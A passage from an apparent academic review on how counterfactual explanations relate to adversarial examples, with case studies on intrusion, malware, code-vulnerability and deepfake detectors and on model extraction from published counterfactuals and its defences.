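His definition has a different problem because it assigns a true label to a list of feature values. A harmful file and a harmless one can have identical values for every feature the classifier uses. Similarly, an applicant who gets a raise to £45,000 and one who lies about her income can submit the same record. In Freiesleben's example, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The true label in such cases belongs to the file or the person, so the same counterfactual can describe an honest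 change for one applicant and a deception for another.

### Why images are easier to get wrong

The same objective often produces sensible advice for loan applications but mostly misclassified inputs for images. Freiesleben attributes this to the number of possible inputs. A small image of a digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and the training images cover a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Images of different classes are also far apart. The nearest input that the classifier puts in another class is therefore likely to be unlike any of the training images, and the classifier is unreliable on such inputs.

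A loan application has fewer features than an image, and they depend on each other in simpler ways. Explanation methods also tend to change only a few features and may limit those changes further, so the altered application is more often realistic. Malware may be closer to the image case. Removing harmful behaviour can change many of a file's features, while a smaller change might alter the classification without removing the behaviour.

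Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Freiesleben cites Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers rely on fragile patterns that predict the class but that people don't use. On this view, an adversarial example truthfully explains the classifier, because it shows a pattern the decision depended on. The classifier's developer would want to know about that pattern, even though it is useless as advice. Freiesleben also doubts that a better distance measure would solve the problem, because many adversarial images look almost identical to the originals and any sensible measure would treat them as close.

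### When the two kinds of method return the same point

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, calculate how much Wachter and colleagues' search overlaps with two well-known ways of generating adversarial examples, DeepFool and a method by Carlini and Wagner known as C&W. They assume that the classifier's score is linear, or that a linear approximation near the input is good enough, and they use squared Euclidean distance. They also attach λ to the distance instead of the penalty, so a smaller λ gives more weight to reaching the target score.

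For a linear score with weights w, Wachter and colleagues' search then changes the input by

(s − f(x)) w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

where s is the target score and f(x) is the original score. DeepFool changes it by −f(x) w / ‖w‖², the shortest step to the boundary. If s is 0, the two changes become equal as λ approaches 0. C&W gives the same result if its own weight c, which multiplies the penalty for missing the target class, equals (s − f(x)) / ‖w‖².

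In the two-feature example, w is (2, 1), ‖w‖² is 5 and f(x) is −2. DeepFool moves (1, 1) to (1.8, 1.4), the nearest point on the boundary. Wachter and colleagues' search stops at about (1.67, 1.33), 0.15 from the boundary, when λ is 1, and 0.018 from it when λ is 0.1. C&W reaches (1.8, 1.4) when c is 0.4. Any larger c would also work in this example, because the penalty disappears at the boundary.

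Wachter and colleagues recommended searching with Manhattan distance, scaled by how much each feature varies. Without the scaling, that search returns (2, 1) in this example, a straight-line distance of 0.45 from DeepFool's point. The proof therefore covers a simplified version of their method and doesn't show that their sparse counterfactuals coincide with adversarial examples.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove upper limits on how far apart the solutions can be. These limits depend on λ, the weights and the original score. They conclude that the solutions are more alike when the original input is close to the boundary. That is true in the linear case, but the limits can be very loose. In the two-feature example, when λ is 1, the limit for DeepFool is 3.6 and the actual gap is 0.15. When λ is 0.1, the gap shrinks to 0.018 and the limit grows to 44. This happens because the limit allows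 for movement in directions that neither method takes.

A similar result holds for C-CHVAE, which generates counterfactuals, and NAE (natural adversarial example), which generates realistic adversarial examples. Both methods search through compressed records. If they use the same encoder and decoder and C-CHVAE holds no feature fixed, their objectives are identical. Their outputs can still differ because both methods sample at random, but the distance between the outputs is provably at most L times the sum of the two search radii. L is the largest factor by which the decoder can stretch the distance between two compressed records. If L is 2 and the radii are 0.5 and 0.6, the outputs are at most 2.2 apart.

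To check the theory, Pawelczyk and colleagues ran the methods on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit data, with a logistic regression and a small neural network for each. No pair of solutions was farther apart than the limit the theory set for it. For the logistic regressions, this mainly confirms that the software worked. The neural networks were a more demanding test because their limits relied on linear approximations, but limits are easy to meet if they are loose.

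They also measured how similarly each pair of methods ranked the changes to the features. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings. The table gives the averages from the paper's 2021 preprint.

| Methods compared | COMPAS, logistic | COMPAS, network | Adult, logistic | Adult, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues, C&W | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Wachter and colleagues, DeepFool | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
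| Wachter and colleagues, NAE | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| C-CHVAE, C&W | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| C-CHVAE, DeepFool | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| C-CHVAE, NAE | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Pawelczyk and colleagues take the high correlations within each family as a sign that the methods are nearly equivalent. The correlations between C-CHVAE and NAE are partly a result of the experiment's design, which gave both methods the same encoder and decoder. For the logistic regressions, Wachter and colleagues' search and DeepFool should in theory have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever the value of λ, because both should move the input in the same direction. The measured correlations of 0.91 and 0.92 suggest that something in the implementation, perhaps the optimiser, departed from the theory. The table also shows that whether a method searches records or codes matters more than whether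 it was designed to explain or to attack.

The paper ends with the question of whether decision makers are tricking their own models when they issue counterfactual explanations. The experiments can't answer this because they included no check of whether the people described by the altered records would have deserved the new decision. If so, DeepFool's output was a correct counterfactual, even though DeepFool was designed to generate adversarial examples.

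### Telling them apart without the true label

A distinction based on the true label is of little use to someone who doesn't know that label. Freiesleben acknowledges that true labels are often expensive to obtain or unknown. A person can check the label of an altered digit by looking at it, and an analyst can check that of an altered file by running it in isolation. But a lender would have to lend to an applicant with an income of £45,000 to find out whether she would repay, and the applicant can't check the lender's judgement at all.

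He suggests that causal knowledge could sometimes replace the label. A change that affects only features with no causal effect on the outcome shouldn't alter the decision. For example, we can tell without a full causal model that owning two more pets doesn't make someone repay a loan. But most features of a loan application are less clear-cut, and a single pixel has no causal role that anyone could describe.

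Plausibility constraints are a more practical answer. Classifiers make more errors where they have little data, so a search that stays close to real data should return fewer misclassified inputs. This helps with errors caused by extrapolation, but not with errors on realistic inputs, which NAE specifically searches for. When C-CHVAE and NAE share an objective, as they do in the proof, the constraint can't distinguish their results.

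Plausibility is even weaker evidence that a verdict is correct when someone has altered the input on purpose. Suppose that 1,000 past files have nearly the same feature values as a counterfactual, and 990 of them were harmless. The counterfactual is plausible, and the verdict "harmless" would be right for about 99 per cent of similar files that nobody has deliberately altered. But if an attacker alters a malicious file to match those values and keeps its harmful behaviour, the verdict is wrong, no matter how many similar files were harmless.

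*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, 2023) describes a method that turns adversarial examples into counterfactual explanations by making them plausible. It generates an adversarial change to an image through a diffusion model, which removes noise-like patterns and leaves changes that a viewer can recognise. The method works whether or not the classifier resists adversarial examples. The resulting image may give a developer too favourable an impression of the classifier, because it doesn't show whether faint noise would also change the decision.

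### Changing the classifier

Adversarial training adds altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels, so that the classifier learns to ignore small, meaningless changes. Jeanneret points to earlier work with such classifiers, in which the search changed an image's meaningful content to change its class. The same search is impractical for producing explanations on ordinary classifiers. This fits Freiesleben's thought experiment, since a classifier that makes fewer errors near the original input leaves fewer for the search to find. *Counterfactual Training* reported a similar improvement from training a classifier on its own counterfactuals.

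The work Jeanneret cites is about images, so its results may not carry over to loan applications or files. Adversarial training protects mainly against changes up to a chosen size, so counterfactuals that make larger changes can still be errors.

### Joining the two searches

Some researchers now use attack methods to find explanations. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) does this for graph neural networks, which classify each item in a network partly by its links to other items. Counterfactual methods for these classifiers mostly delete links, while attacks mostly add them. *ATEX-CF* uses both kinds of change. Trying every possible new link would take too long, so it chooses promising ones with techniques from research on attacks.

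In the paper's example, a lender approves applicants who have an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 and three connections, so the lender refuses her. Removing a connection can't help, but adding a fourth would get her the loan. A connection to a billionaire would work but would be unrealistic, so the method looks for a connection to someone more like her.

Its objective adds up three penalties: one for failing to change the prediction, one for each link added or removed, and one for implausible changes to the network. Part of the plausibility penalty divides the change in each person's number of connections by one more than the original number. A new link therefore adds 1/4 for someone with three connections but only 1/1,000 for someone with 999. If the billionaire is well connected, this part of the penalty favours the link described as implausible in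 the example. Another part penalises changes in how closely people's contacts are connected to each other, which may or may not offset this.

Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that the links added by a successful attack closely resemble the part of the network that a counterfactual explanation would identify. They support this with a gradient-based argument and similarity measurements. Even if the hypothesis holds, the objective has no term for the true label, so the new prediction may be right or wrong. In another of their examples, a classifier mistakes an AI paper for theoretical mathematics because the paper lacks citations to AI conferences. Adding a link to a prize-winning AI paper corrects the mistake, so the result is not an adversarial example, even though the idea of adding links came from attacks.

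## Use by defenders: intrusion, malware, fraud and code-vulnerability classifiers

A network intrusion detector raises an alert when it classifies traffic as part of an attack rather than as normal. Analysts in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems, then decide which alerts need a response. They want to know why the detector raised an alert and whether it is a false alarm. If the attack is real, they also want a rule that separates that kind of traffic from normal traffic.

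Suppose a detector flags a computer that opened 2,000 connections in a minute, and a counterfactual shows that the detector would have classified the same record as normal with 300 connections. The analyst then knows that the alert depended on the number of connections. She still can't tell whether the alert is false, but she can check what opened the connections. If a backup program runs at that hour and opens thousands of them, the alert is probably a false alarm.

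A counterfactual is actionable for a security analyst if she can turn it into a firewall rule or some other defence. She can't make the change it describes, as a loan applicant might try to, because someone else sent the traffic.

Galwaduge and Samarabandu write in *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* that most work on explaining intrusion detectors uses feature attribution. An early exception, from 2018, used adversarial examples to explain records the detector had misclassified. This helps a developer who already knows which records were misclassified, but an analyst looking at a new alert doesn't yet know whether the detector is right.

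### Explaining 1,000 attack records

Galwaduge and Samarabandu compared their diffusion method with earlier methods on three public datasets. Each record describes a flow, a series of packets exchanged between two computers, using features such as its duration and number of packets. They trained neural networks to tell attacks from normal traffic, generated counterfactuals for 1,000 attack records from each dataset, and averaged the results of five random runs.

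Their guided diffusion method, described earlier, takes 2,500 small steps. To make it faster, they used distillation: they trained a second model to do the work of two steps in one, and repeated this until 250 steps were enough. Among the rival methods, VCNet trains a variational autoencoder alongside the classifier, and SCD is an earlier diffusion method.

The table shows the share of attack records for which each method found at least one valid counterfactual, and the average number of features it changed.

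| Method | UNSW-NB15: valid | Changed, of 34 | CIC-DDoS-2019: valid | Changed, of 32 | CIC-IDS-2017: valid | Changed, of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 0% | 6.5 | 0% | 6.3 | 0% | 32.9 |
| DiCE | 99% | 33.2 | 4% | 3.8 | 100% | 3.6 |
| VCNet | 97% | 34.0 | 97% | 20.2 | 93% | 30.0 |
| SCD | 80% | 22.6 | 100% | 21.0 | 100% | 38.4 |
| New method | 100% | 19.5 | 100% | 22.6 | 100% | 34.1 |
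| New method, distilled | 100% | 17.9 | 99% | 16.3 | 100% | 30.7 |

On UNSW-NB15, DiCE nearly always found a valid counterfactual, but it changed almost every feature, so an analyst couldn't tell which ones mattered. On CIC-DDoS-2019, it succeeded for only 4 per cent of the records, and its average of 3.8 changes comes mostly from failed attempts, since the averages evidently include invalid counterfactuals.

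The distilled model succeeded on all three datasets and took half a second to two seconds per record. However, it changed at least half of the features each time, and an analyst looking through 18 changes will probably struggle to say why the alert fired. It also usually needed several attempts. Of the counterfactuals it generated for each record (apparently ten), an average of only 5.0 were valid on UNSW-NB15 and 3.9 on CIC-DDoS-2019.

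On CIC-IDS-2017, DiCE's explanations were clearly better than the distilled model's. They were valid for every record, changed fewer than four features, and fitted the data more closely, as measured by the local outlier factor. But DiCE took 36 seconds per record, so explaining 1,000 alerts would take ten hours, compared with nine minutes for the distilled model.

The comparison may be unfair to the older methods. FACE scored zero on UNSW-NB15, although it is designed to return only real records that the classifier already puts in the target class. C-CHVAE also scored zero, although it should return only records that change the prediction, which suggests a problem with the software or its settings. Galwaduge and Samarabandu also describe DiCE as making random changes, so they seem to have tested a random version instead of the gradient search described earlier. They doubt that methods designed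 for algorithmic recourse suit network intrusion data, and they may be right, but their case would be stronger if the older methods had failed in ways that their designs could explain.

### Traffic that could not exist

A feature vector is realisable if some file, network flow or transaction could produce it. Software calculates all the features of a flow from the same packets, so the features constrain each other. For example, the total length of the packets can't exceed the number of packets multiplied by the length of the longest one. Card payments have similar constraints, since the country of a payment can't change unless the shop's location changes too.

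Galwaduge and Samarabandu print five counterfactuals for one attack flow from CIC-DDoS-2019. The table shows some of the features.

| Feature | Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Length of longest packet sent | 581 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total length of packets sent | 1,162 | 0 | 0 | 77,926 | 77,926 | 0 |
| Sent packets with a PSH flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
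| Duration in microseconds | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Packets per second | 666,668 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Classifier's verdict | attack | attack | normal | attack | normal | normal |

Counterfactuals 3 and 4 each contain a single packet of length zero, yet their total length is 77,926. In counterfactual 5, six packets carry a PSH flag, but the flow has only one packet. The packet rates are also wrong in all five. The original flow sent two packets in three microseconds, or about 667,000 per second. One packet in one microsecond would be a million per second, but the counterfactuals give 0.04. None of the five is realisable, and the classifier still classifies two of them as attacks, so those two aren't valid either.

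The paper presents this variety as a benefit because it gives analysts different viewpoints on an attack. One option it mentions is increasing the standard deviation of packet length, which counterfactuals 3 and 4 raise to 1,150. But the standard deviation of a single packet's length is always zero, so no network traffic could show that change.

The method still scored well on plausibility, because the local outlier factor doesn't measure whether a record's values agree with each other. Rescaling may have caused some of the contradictions. The generator works with values rescaled by their rank in the data, and a small error in rank can become a large one when converted back into bytes or packets.

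An unrealisable counterfactual can still describe the classifier accurately, because the classifier does assign those feature values to the normal class. A developer could learn from it that the classifier ignores contradictions between features. An analyst has less use for it, because she will never see such traffic, and a rule based on it could be meaningless.

One way to avoid the problem is to change only basic quantities, such as the length and timing of each packet, and recalculate everything else. For software, the surest check is to produce the altered file and extract its features again. Researchers often can't do this because many malware datasets provide extracted features but restrict access to the files (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, *Recent Advances in Malware Detection*, 2025). Harmless files are especially hard to get, and one collection releases nearly ten million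 malicious files but none of its harmless ones. The lack of harmless files also makes it harder to judge whether a counterfactual is plausible, since a counterfactual for a malicious file should resemble a harmless one.

### From counterfactuals to filtering rules

A single counterfactual explains one alert, but a defender would like a rule that covers a whole attack. Galwaduge and Samarabandu derived such rules for two types of attack. For each type, they first removed all examples of it from the training data so that it would be new to the classifier. For the first, labelled "Analysis" in the UNSW-NB15 data, the classifier was still right 82 per cent of the time.

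They then generated counterfactuals for the attack records and trained a decision tree to tell the two groups apart. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions. They kept the paths on which more than 90 per cent of the records were counterfactuals, removed redundant conditions, and treated the remaining lists as rules that describe normal traffic.

One rule for the Analysis attack requires a connection state below 2, a protocol from 1 to 46, and limited variation in packet timing. The state and protocol numbers are codes for categories, so a range such as 1 to 46 may group unrelated protocols, which makes the rule hard to interpret.

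The second attack floods its target with traffic using LDAP, a protocol for looking up entries in a directory. One of the rules for this attack requires a protocol number from 4 to 11, along with several other conditions. The only common protocol in that range is TCP, number 6, but the attack flow in the table above used UDP, number 17. The rule may do little more than separate TCP from UDP. A lot of normal traffic, including most lookups of website addresses, also uses UDP and would fail the rule.

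The paper's abstract states that the rules "show the ability to effectively filter out incoming attack queries", but the paper does not test this. Its discussion section says that such a test was out of scope, and the conclusion leaves it to future work.

The decision tree needs testing because it is never trained on real normal traffic. Suppose every attack flow sends at least 900 packets per second and every counterfactual sends at most 100. Standard decision-tree software puts the threshold halfway, at 500. The tree would then label a video call that sends 600 packets per second as an attack, even if the classifier only flags flows above 850. The procedure as printed also has no step for removing invalid counterfactuals, so the tree may learn to label as normal some records that the classifier still labels as attacks.

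For comparison, Galwaduge and Samarabandu trained the tree on real normal records instead of counterfactuals. The resulting rules relied on features that many attacks share, such as logins to file servers. They prefer the counterfactual rules because those are more specific to each attack. This could help an analyst identify an attack, but they did not measure how many attacks either set of rules stops or how much normal traffic it blocks, which determine its value as a filter. Once the generator exists, deriving rules no longer requires the training data, as they say, but the generator itself has to learn from that data.

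### Malware unlike anything in the training data

Malware classifiers often sort malicious files into families of related programs. When a new family appears, the classifier can only assign the new files to families it was trained on, and it may do so with high confidence. This is a form of concept drift, in which new data no longer resemble the training data.

*CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that detects files that don't fit any known family and explains what is new about them. It trains an autoencoder to compress each file's features so that files from the same family end up close together and files from different families far apart. It flags a new file if its distance from the centre of every known family is unusual for that family. To explain the result, it takes the most typical file in the nearest family and looks for the small set of features that, if copied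 to the new file, would bring it closest to that family's centre.

This resembles a search for a counterfactual, except that the altered file doesn't have to cross a decision boundary. Yang and colleagues dropped that requirement because new files are often so far from every known family that changing a few features can't take them across. A search that only rewards crossing the boundary then has nothing to guide it.

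They tested the explanations on one Android malware family, FakeDoc, and one type of network intrusion, both left out of training.

| | FakeDoc malware | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from nearest class before changes | 5.36 | 11.72 |
| After changes chosen by CADE | 0.07 | 2.35 |
| After changes chosen by a boundary-based method | 3.96 | 6.18 |
| Share that crossed the boundary with CADE | 97.6% | 1.4% |
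| Share that crossed with the boundary-based method | 0% | 0.4% |

Nearly all of the altered FakeDoc files would count as valid counterfactuals. For the intrusion data, the explanations mostly show what makes a flow unusual without producing a version that the system would classify as familiar. CADE's advantage on distance is unsurprising because it minimises distance.

In the paper's example, a FakeDoc file, CADE selected 42 of 1,340 features, 27 of which were present in the file. Many involved permission to read or send text messages. Outside reports describe FakeDoc as malware that signs victims up for paid text-message services, a key difference from GingerMaster, the nearest known family. An analyst could therefore have worked out from the list what the new family does, although 42 features is a lot to read.

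Yang and colleagues distinguish CADE's explanations from adversarial attacks partly by realisability. An attacker's altered malware must run and still do harm, which makes it harder to create. Nobody has to build the altered file that CADE describes, because the analyst only needs the list of features. This is reasonable for a tool that helps people understand new malware, but a filtering rule would need stricter checks.

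CADE was also tested on a security company's collection of 20,613 malicious Windows files from 395 families. After training on ten families, it detected 153 of the 160 new families in the test data. The explanations were inspected only briefly. To distinguish Tinba, which attacks users of banking websites, from the nearest known family, CADE selected 45 features, including the use of an encryption library.

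CADE's autoencoder is separate from the classifier it monitors. *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) criticises this because the autoencoder may miss patterns that the classifier relies on. CADE can show an analyst how a file differs from a known family, but that difference may not be why the classifier made its decision.

*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) also explains drift through rules that people can read. Its method learns one set of rules from the original files of six malware families and another from artificially evolved versions. Comparing the two sets shows which features changed.

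### Finding the flaw in vulnerable code

When a classifier flags code as vulnerable, the developer needs to know which lines to fix. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents CFExplainer for classifiers that read code as a graph. The graph's nodes are statements, and a link joins two statements if one passes data to the other or determines whether it runs. CFExplainer looks for the smallest set of links whose removal would change the verdict to "not vulnerable".

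It gives each link a number between 0 and 1, where a lower number means that the link is closer to removal. A gradient search adjusts these numbers to minimise

α × (probability of the original verdict) + (1 − α) × (difference from the original graph)

where α sets the balance between changing the verdict and keeping the graph the same. CFExplainer then removes the links with the lowest numbers, eight by default. To offer several explanations, it tries every combination of those links, of which there are 255, and keeps the ones that change the verdict.

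In one example, a function in tcpdump, a program for inspecting network traffic, copied a name into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it would fit or marking where the copy ended. The smallest change CFExplainer found pointed to the statement that did the copying. Some of the other methods missed the cause, and the rest included unrelated statements.

The advantage was smaller in the main test, which used functions with known fixes. An explanation counted as correct if it included statements that the fix had deleted or changed. CFExplainer's explanations were correct for 54 to 61 per cent of functions, depending on the classifier, compared with 53 to 61 per cent for GNNExplainer, an attribution method. CFExplainer led by more than three percentage points on only one of the four classifiers. Chu and colleagues report average improvements of 12 to 28 per cent, but these averages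 include comparisons with weaker methods. Only about one in seven of the statements CFExplainer selected were part of the fix.

The classifiers were also poor. They were right 71 to 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for a program that called every function safe. The 67 per cent figure assumes that about a third of the functions were vulnerable, as the published scores imply, although the paper describes the data as balanced. About four in ten of the classifiers' alerts were false, but Chu and colleagues explained only the correct ones, because they considered it unfair to include the others. The test therefore doesn't show whether CFExplainer would help a developer recognise a false alarm.

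Realisability is a problem here too. A developer can't simply delete a link between two statements, and there may be no working program that matches the altered graph. In the tcpdump example, the counterfactual showed the developer where to look, but it didn't provide the actual fix, which was to limit the length of the copy and mark its end. Chu and colleagues mention an earlier method that alters the text of the code instead, so a developer can at least try to compile the result.

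### Faked images of people

Fraudsters can impersonate someone with a deepfake, a realistic image or video that AI has generated or altered. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026) generates counterfactual images for classifiers that detect deepfakes.

The method uses a rectified flow model, an image generator related to diffusion models. The detector guides the generator towards the other verdict, and the detector's map of important areas determines where the edits go. Changing when this guidance starts changes how strong the edits are. The generator has already learned from other images what realistic ones look like, so the method doesn't have to train it on the detector's data.

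A counterfactual explanation for a deepfake detector can also be an adversarial example. If the counterfactual generator edits a deepfake until the detector classifies it as real, the image is still fake. The new classification is wrong, so the image is an adversarial example under Freiesleben's definition, however natural it looks. An investigator can still use it to see which details the detector treats as signs of a fake, but not as an example of a genuine image.

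### What working analysts make of explanations

The evidence on whether counterfactuals help security staff is limited. Tech Scoop's *Human-Centered Explainability Is the Next Frontier of AI Security Interfaces*, a newsletter article, describes an experiment in which experienced analysts and trained participants used a mock security dashboard. One type of explanation was a counterfactual, such as that an alert's risk score would fall from 78 to 42 per cent if the source address had a neutral reputation instead of a bad one. Others gave a confidence score or a short written reason.

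According to Tech Scoop, counterfactuals were particularly helpful for complex alerts, but participants spent longer on them. Written reasons were the quickest to read, but people tended to accept them too readily. The design that worked best showed the confidence score first and let participants open the other explanations. The article gives no scores or number of participants, so it doesn't show how large these effects were.

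*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* reports a field study in which 12 employees of a security operations centre judged whether real alarms from their workplace indicated a security problem, and explained each decision. Their judgements were right in 83 per cent of cases, but only 39 per cent of their explanations gave the actual cause. The study didn't test counterfactuals, but it suggests that these analysts needed more help with why an alarm had occurred than with whether it was real. A counterfactual might provide some of that help if the classifier relied on features connected to the cause.

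Explanations also take time to interpret. University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes interviews with 32 security professionals in industries such as finance and health care. AI tools could reduce the number of alerts, but interpreting the tools' explanations, confidence scores and evidence became a new source of strain. Ten counterfactuals from the distilled diffusion model for one alert on UNSW-NB15, with about 18 changes in each, would give an analyst about 180 changes to read. She would be better off with one realisable counterfactual that changes two or three features, and the option to ask for another.

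## What published counterfactuals reveal about the model and its training data

A lender that answers "refused" tells the applicant only which side of the decision boundary her application is on. A counterfactual gives her a second input with a different class, and the boundary usually passes close to it. Someone who collects enough counterfactuals may be able to copy the classifier well enough to use it, which researchers call model extraction. Counterfactuals can also reveal information about the people whose records the lender used for training.

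### How much one counterfactual gives away

In the two-feature example, where the boundary is 2a + b = 5, the nearest counterfactual to (1, 1) by Euclidean distance is (1.8, 1.4). The shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, so the changes in a and b have the same ratio as their weights. Someone who knows that the classifier is linear and that the search used Euclidean distance can therefore work out the whole line, because they have a point on it and its direction. One counterfactual is enough for any number of features. Someone who knew only that the classifier is linear would need as many boundary points as there are features.

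The nearest counterfactual by Manhattan distance, (2, 1), reveals less, showing only that a unit of a adds more to the score than a unit of b. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) reports a similar difference on real data. Copies of a model built from only a few counterfactuals were better when the search had used Euclidean distance.

Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that the line from an input to its closest counterfactual meets a smooth curved boundary at a right angle, just as it does a flat one. But each counterfactual gives a curved boundary's direction at only one point, so a good copy of the model needs counterfactuals from many parts of the boundary.

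A diverse set of counterfactuals helps both loan applicants and anyone trying to copy the classifier. Seeing both (2, 1) and (1, 3) gives an applicant different ways to get the loan and shows a copier different parts of the boundary. Adding (2.1, 1) would help neither of them much, because it is so close to (2, 1). In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) found that copies improved when DiCE returned more counterfactuals per query and when they gave more weight to diversity and proximity. A lender can't stop diverse counterfactuals from revealing this extra information without also giving honest applicants less choice.

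### How closely copies matched the original

Aïvodji and colleagues trained small neural networks on Adult, COMPAS and the records of Taiwanese credit card holders. They then trained copies using a limited number of queries, each of which returned one counterfactual, and measured how often a copy and its original assigned test inputs to the same class. The table shows this agreement when the copier had realistic inputs to submit but didn't know the original network's design.

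| Dataset | 100 queries | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | Labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 89.3% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 94.7% | 81.3% (8,059 queries) |
| COMPAS | 88.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 92.4% | 85.0% (1,192 queries) |
| Credit cards | 97.1% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 88.5% (4,948 queries) |

Two of the labels-only copies probably learned nothing, so the last column probably exaggerates how much more valuable counterfactuals are than labels. The Adult copy was right 76.1 per cent of the time, almost exactly the share of people who earn no more than $50,000, so it seems to have put everyone in that class. The credit card copy was right 77.9 per cent of the time, about the share of cardholders who don't default. If both copies gave the same answer for everyone, doing so was enough to agree with the original 81 per cent of the time on Adult and 89 per cent on the credit card data.

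Agreement also depended heavily on whether the inputs were realistic. When Aïvodji and colleagues drew their queries for the Adult dataset at random from all possible values, agreement was 82 per cent after 100 queries and only 86 per cent after 1,000.

Wang and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, using two artificial datasets and three real ones and running each test 100 times. With few queries, copies trained with counterfactuals agreed with the original model more often than copies trained only on labels. The gap narrowed as the number of queries grew, because enough labels can also produce a good copy, so counterfactuals mainly reduce the number of queries needed.

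Wang and colleagues also identified a weakness in the earlier copies. An input is usually farther from the boundary than its counterfactual, so a copy trained on both tends to put the boundary halfway between them. In the two-feature example, that would be at a = 1.5 instead of 2. Their method avoids this error by using counterfactuals from both sides of the boundary, which are about equally close to it. The method works only if the service provides counterfactuals for acceptances as well as refusals.

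Dissanayake and Dutta copied a neural network without needing explanations of acceptances, by taking into account that counterfactuals lie near the decision boundary. With 400 queries and no knowledge of the original network's design, their copies agreed with it on 94 to 97 per cent of test inputs across four datasets. Copies made with Aïvodji and colleagues' method agreed on 90 or 91 per cent in the same tests.

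None of these studies copied an intrusion or malware detector. High agreement on ordinary inputs may also overstate how useful a copy is for evasion, which depends on how well the copy matches the original near the decision boundary. Copying is still a concern for a detector's owner, because someone with a copy can study it without querying the original.

Copying a model can also have an innocent purpose. Dissanayake and Dutta suggest that applicants could pool their counterfactuals to estimate their chances before applying, which would help where each credit card application lowers the applicant's credit score.

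### How many counterfactuals a copy needs

Dissanayake and Dutta also calculate how a copy's error depends on the number of counterfactuals. Each nearest counterfactual determines a flat surface that touches the boundary there. If the accepted region is convex, meaning it has no dents, these surfaces enclose it. The copy accepts everything inside the enclosure, so its errors are the inputs in the gaps between the flat surfaces and the true boundary.

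With n counterfactuals and d features, the expected share of such errors shrinks roughly in proportion to

n^(−2/(d − 1))

Halving the error takes twice as many counterfactuals with three features, 32 times as many with 11, and 1,024 times as many with 21. These figures assume that inputs are spread evenly over all possible values, so they may overstate how well having many features protects a classifier. Real records occupy a small part of that space, and a real classifier's boundary may be much simpler than a general curved surface. These differences probably explain why a few hundred counterfactuals were enough in the experiments.

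The boundary of a common type of neural network consists of flat pieces, so Dissanayake and Dutta use a different argument for it. They divide the space of inputs into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each cell it crosses. One nearest counterfactual in each of these cells then gives a complete copy. For n random queries, the probability of this is at least

1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ

Here k is the number of cells that the boundary crosses. Each of these cells contains the nearest counterfactuals of some share of all possible inputs, and v is the smallest of those shares. If k is 100, v is at most 0.01, and the formula requires at least 757 queries to guarantee a 95 per cent chance of a complete copy. If v is 0.001, it requires about 7,600. Dissanayake and Dutta acknowledge that they can't determine k and v exactly, so an owner can't use the formula to set a safe limit on queries.

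If a linear classifier explains only refusals, n random queries give an attacker a complete copy with probability 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ, where v is the share of possible inputs that the classifier rejects. If it rejects 30 per cent of them, ten queries give a 97 per cent chance of a complete copy. If it also explains acceptances, one query is enough. Explaining only refusals does little harm to honest applicants, since few people ask why they got a loan, but it barely protects a linear model.

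### Defences against copying

A limit on queries has to be low to make much difference, because 100 queries gave 88 to 97 per cent agreement in the first study. Such a limit also stops an applicant from asking for alternatives when she can't use the first suggestion. Owners can monitor queries for unusual patterns instead, but Aïvodji and colleagues point out that a small batch of realistic queries looks like ordinary use, especially if it comes from several accounts. They also mention watermarks, hidden patterns that let an owner recognise a copy of the classifier, but these are useful only if the copier offers the copy to the public.

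Another defence is to give coarser answers. Suppose the lender rounds the counterfactual (1.8, 1.4) up to whole units and returns (2, 2). The classifier still accepts it, but both features now change by the same amount, which wrongly suggests that they have equal weight. The drawback for the applicant is a larger suggested change, with a Euclidean distance of 1.41 instead of 0.89. Someone who collects many rounded answers could still narrow down where the boundary lies.

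Moving counterfactuals farther past the decision boundary seems to hide little about the model. Wang and colleagues raised the minimum probability required of a counterfactual from 0.6 to 0.9, and their copies of the model were almost as good as before. Neural networks often become confident within a short distance of the boundary, so even a counterfactual with a probability of 0.9 can be close to it.

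Dissanayake and Dutta tested whether the choice of search method matters. The table shows how often their copies agreed with a network trained on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity borrowers.

| Type of counterfactual | 100 queries | 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest by Euclidean distance | 95% | 96% |
| Nearest by Manhattan distance | 95% | 96% |
| DiCE with some features fixed | 94% | 95% |
| Nearest real record | 95% | 96% |
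| ROAR | 92% | 95% |
| C-CHVAE | 80% | 82% |

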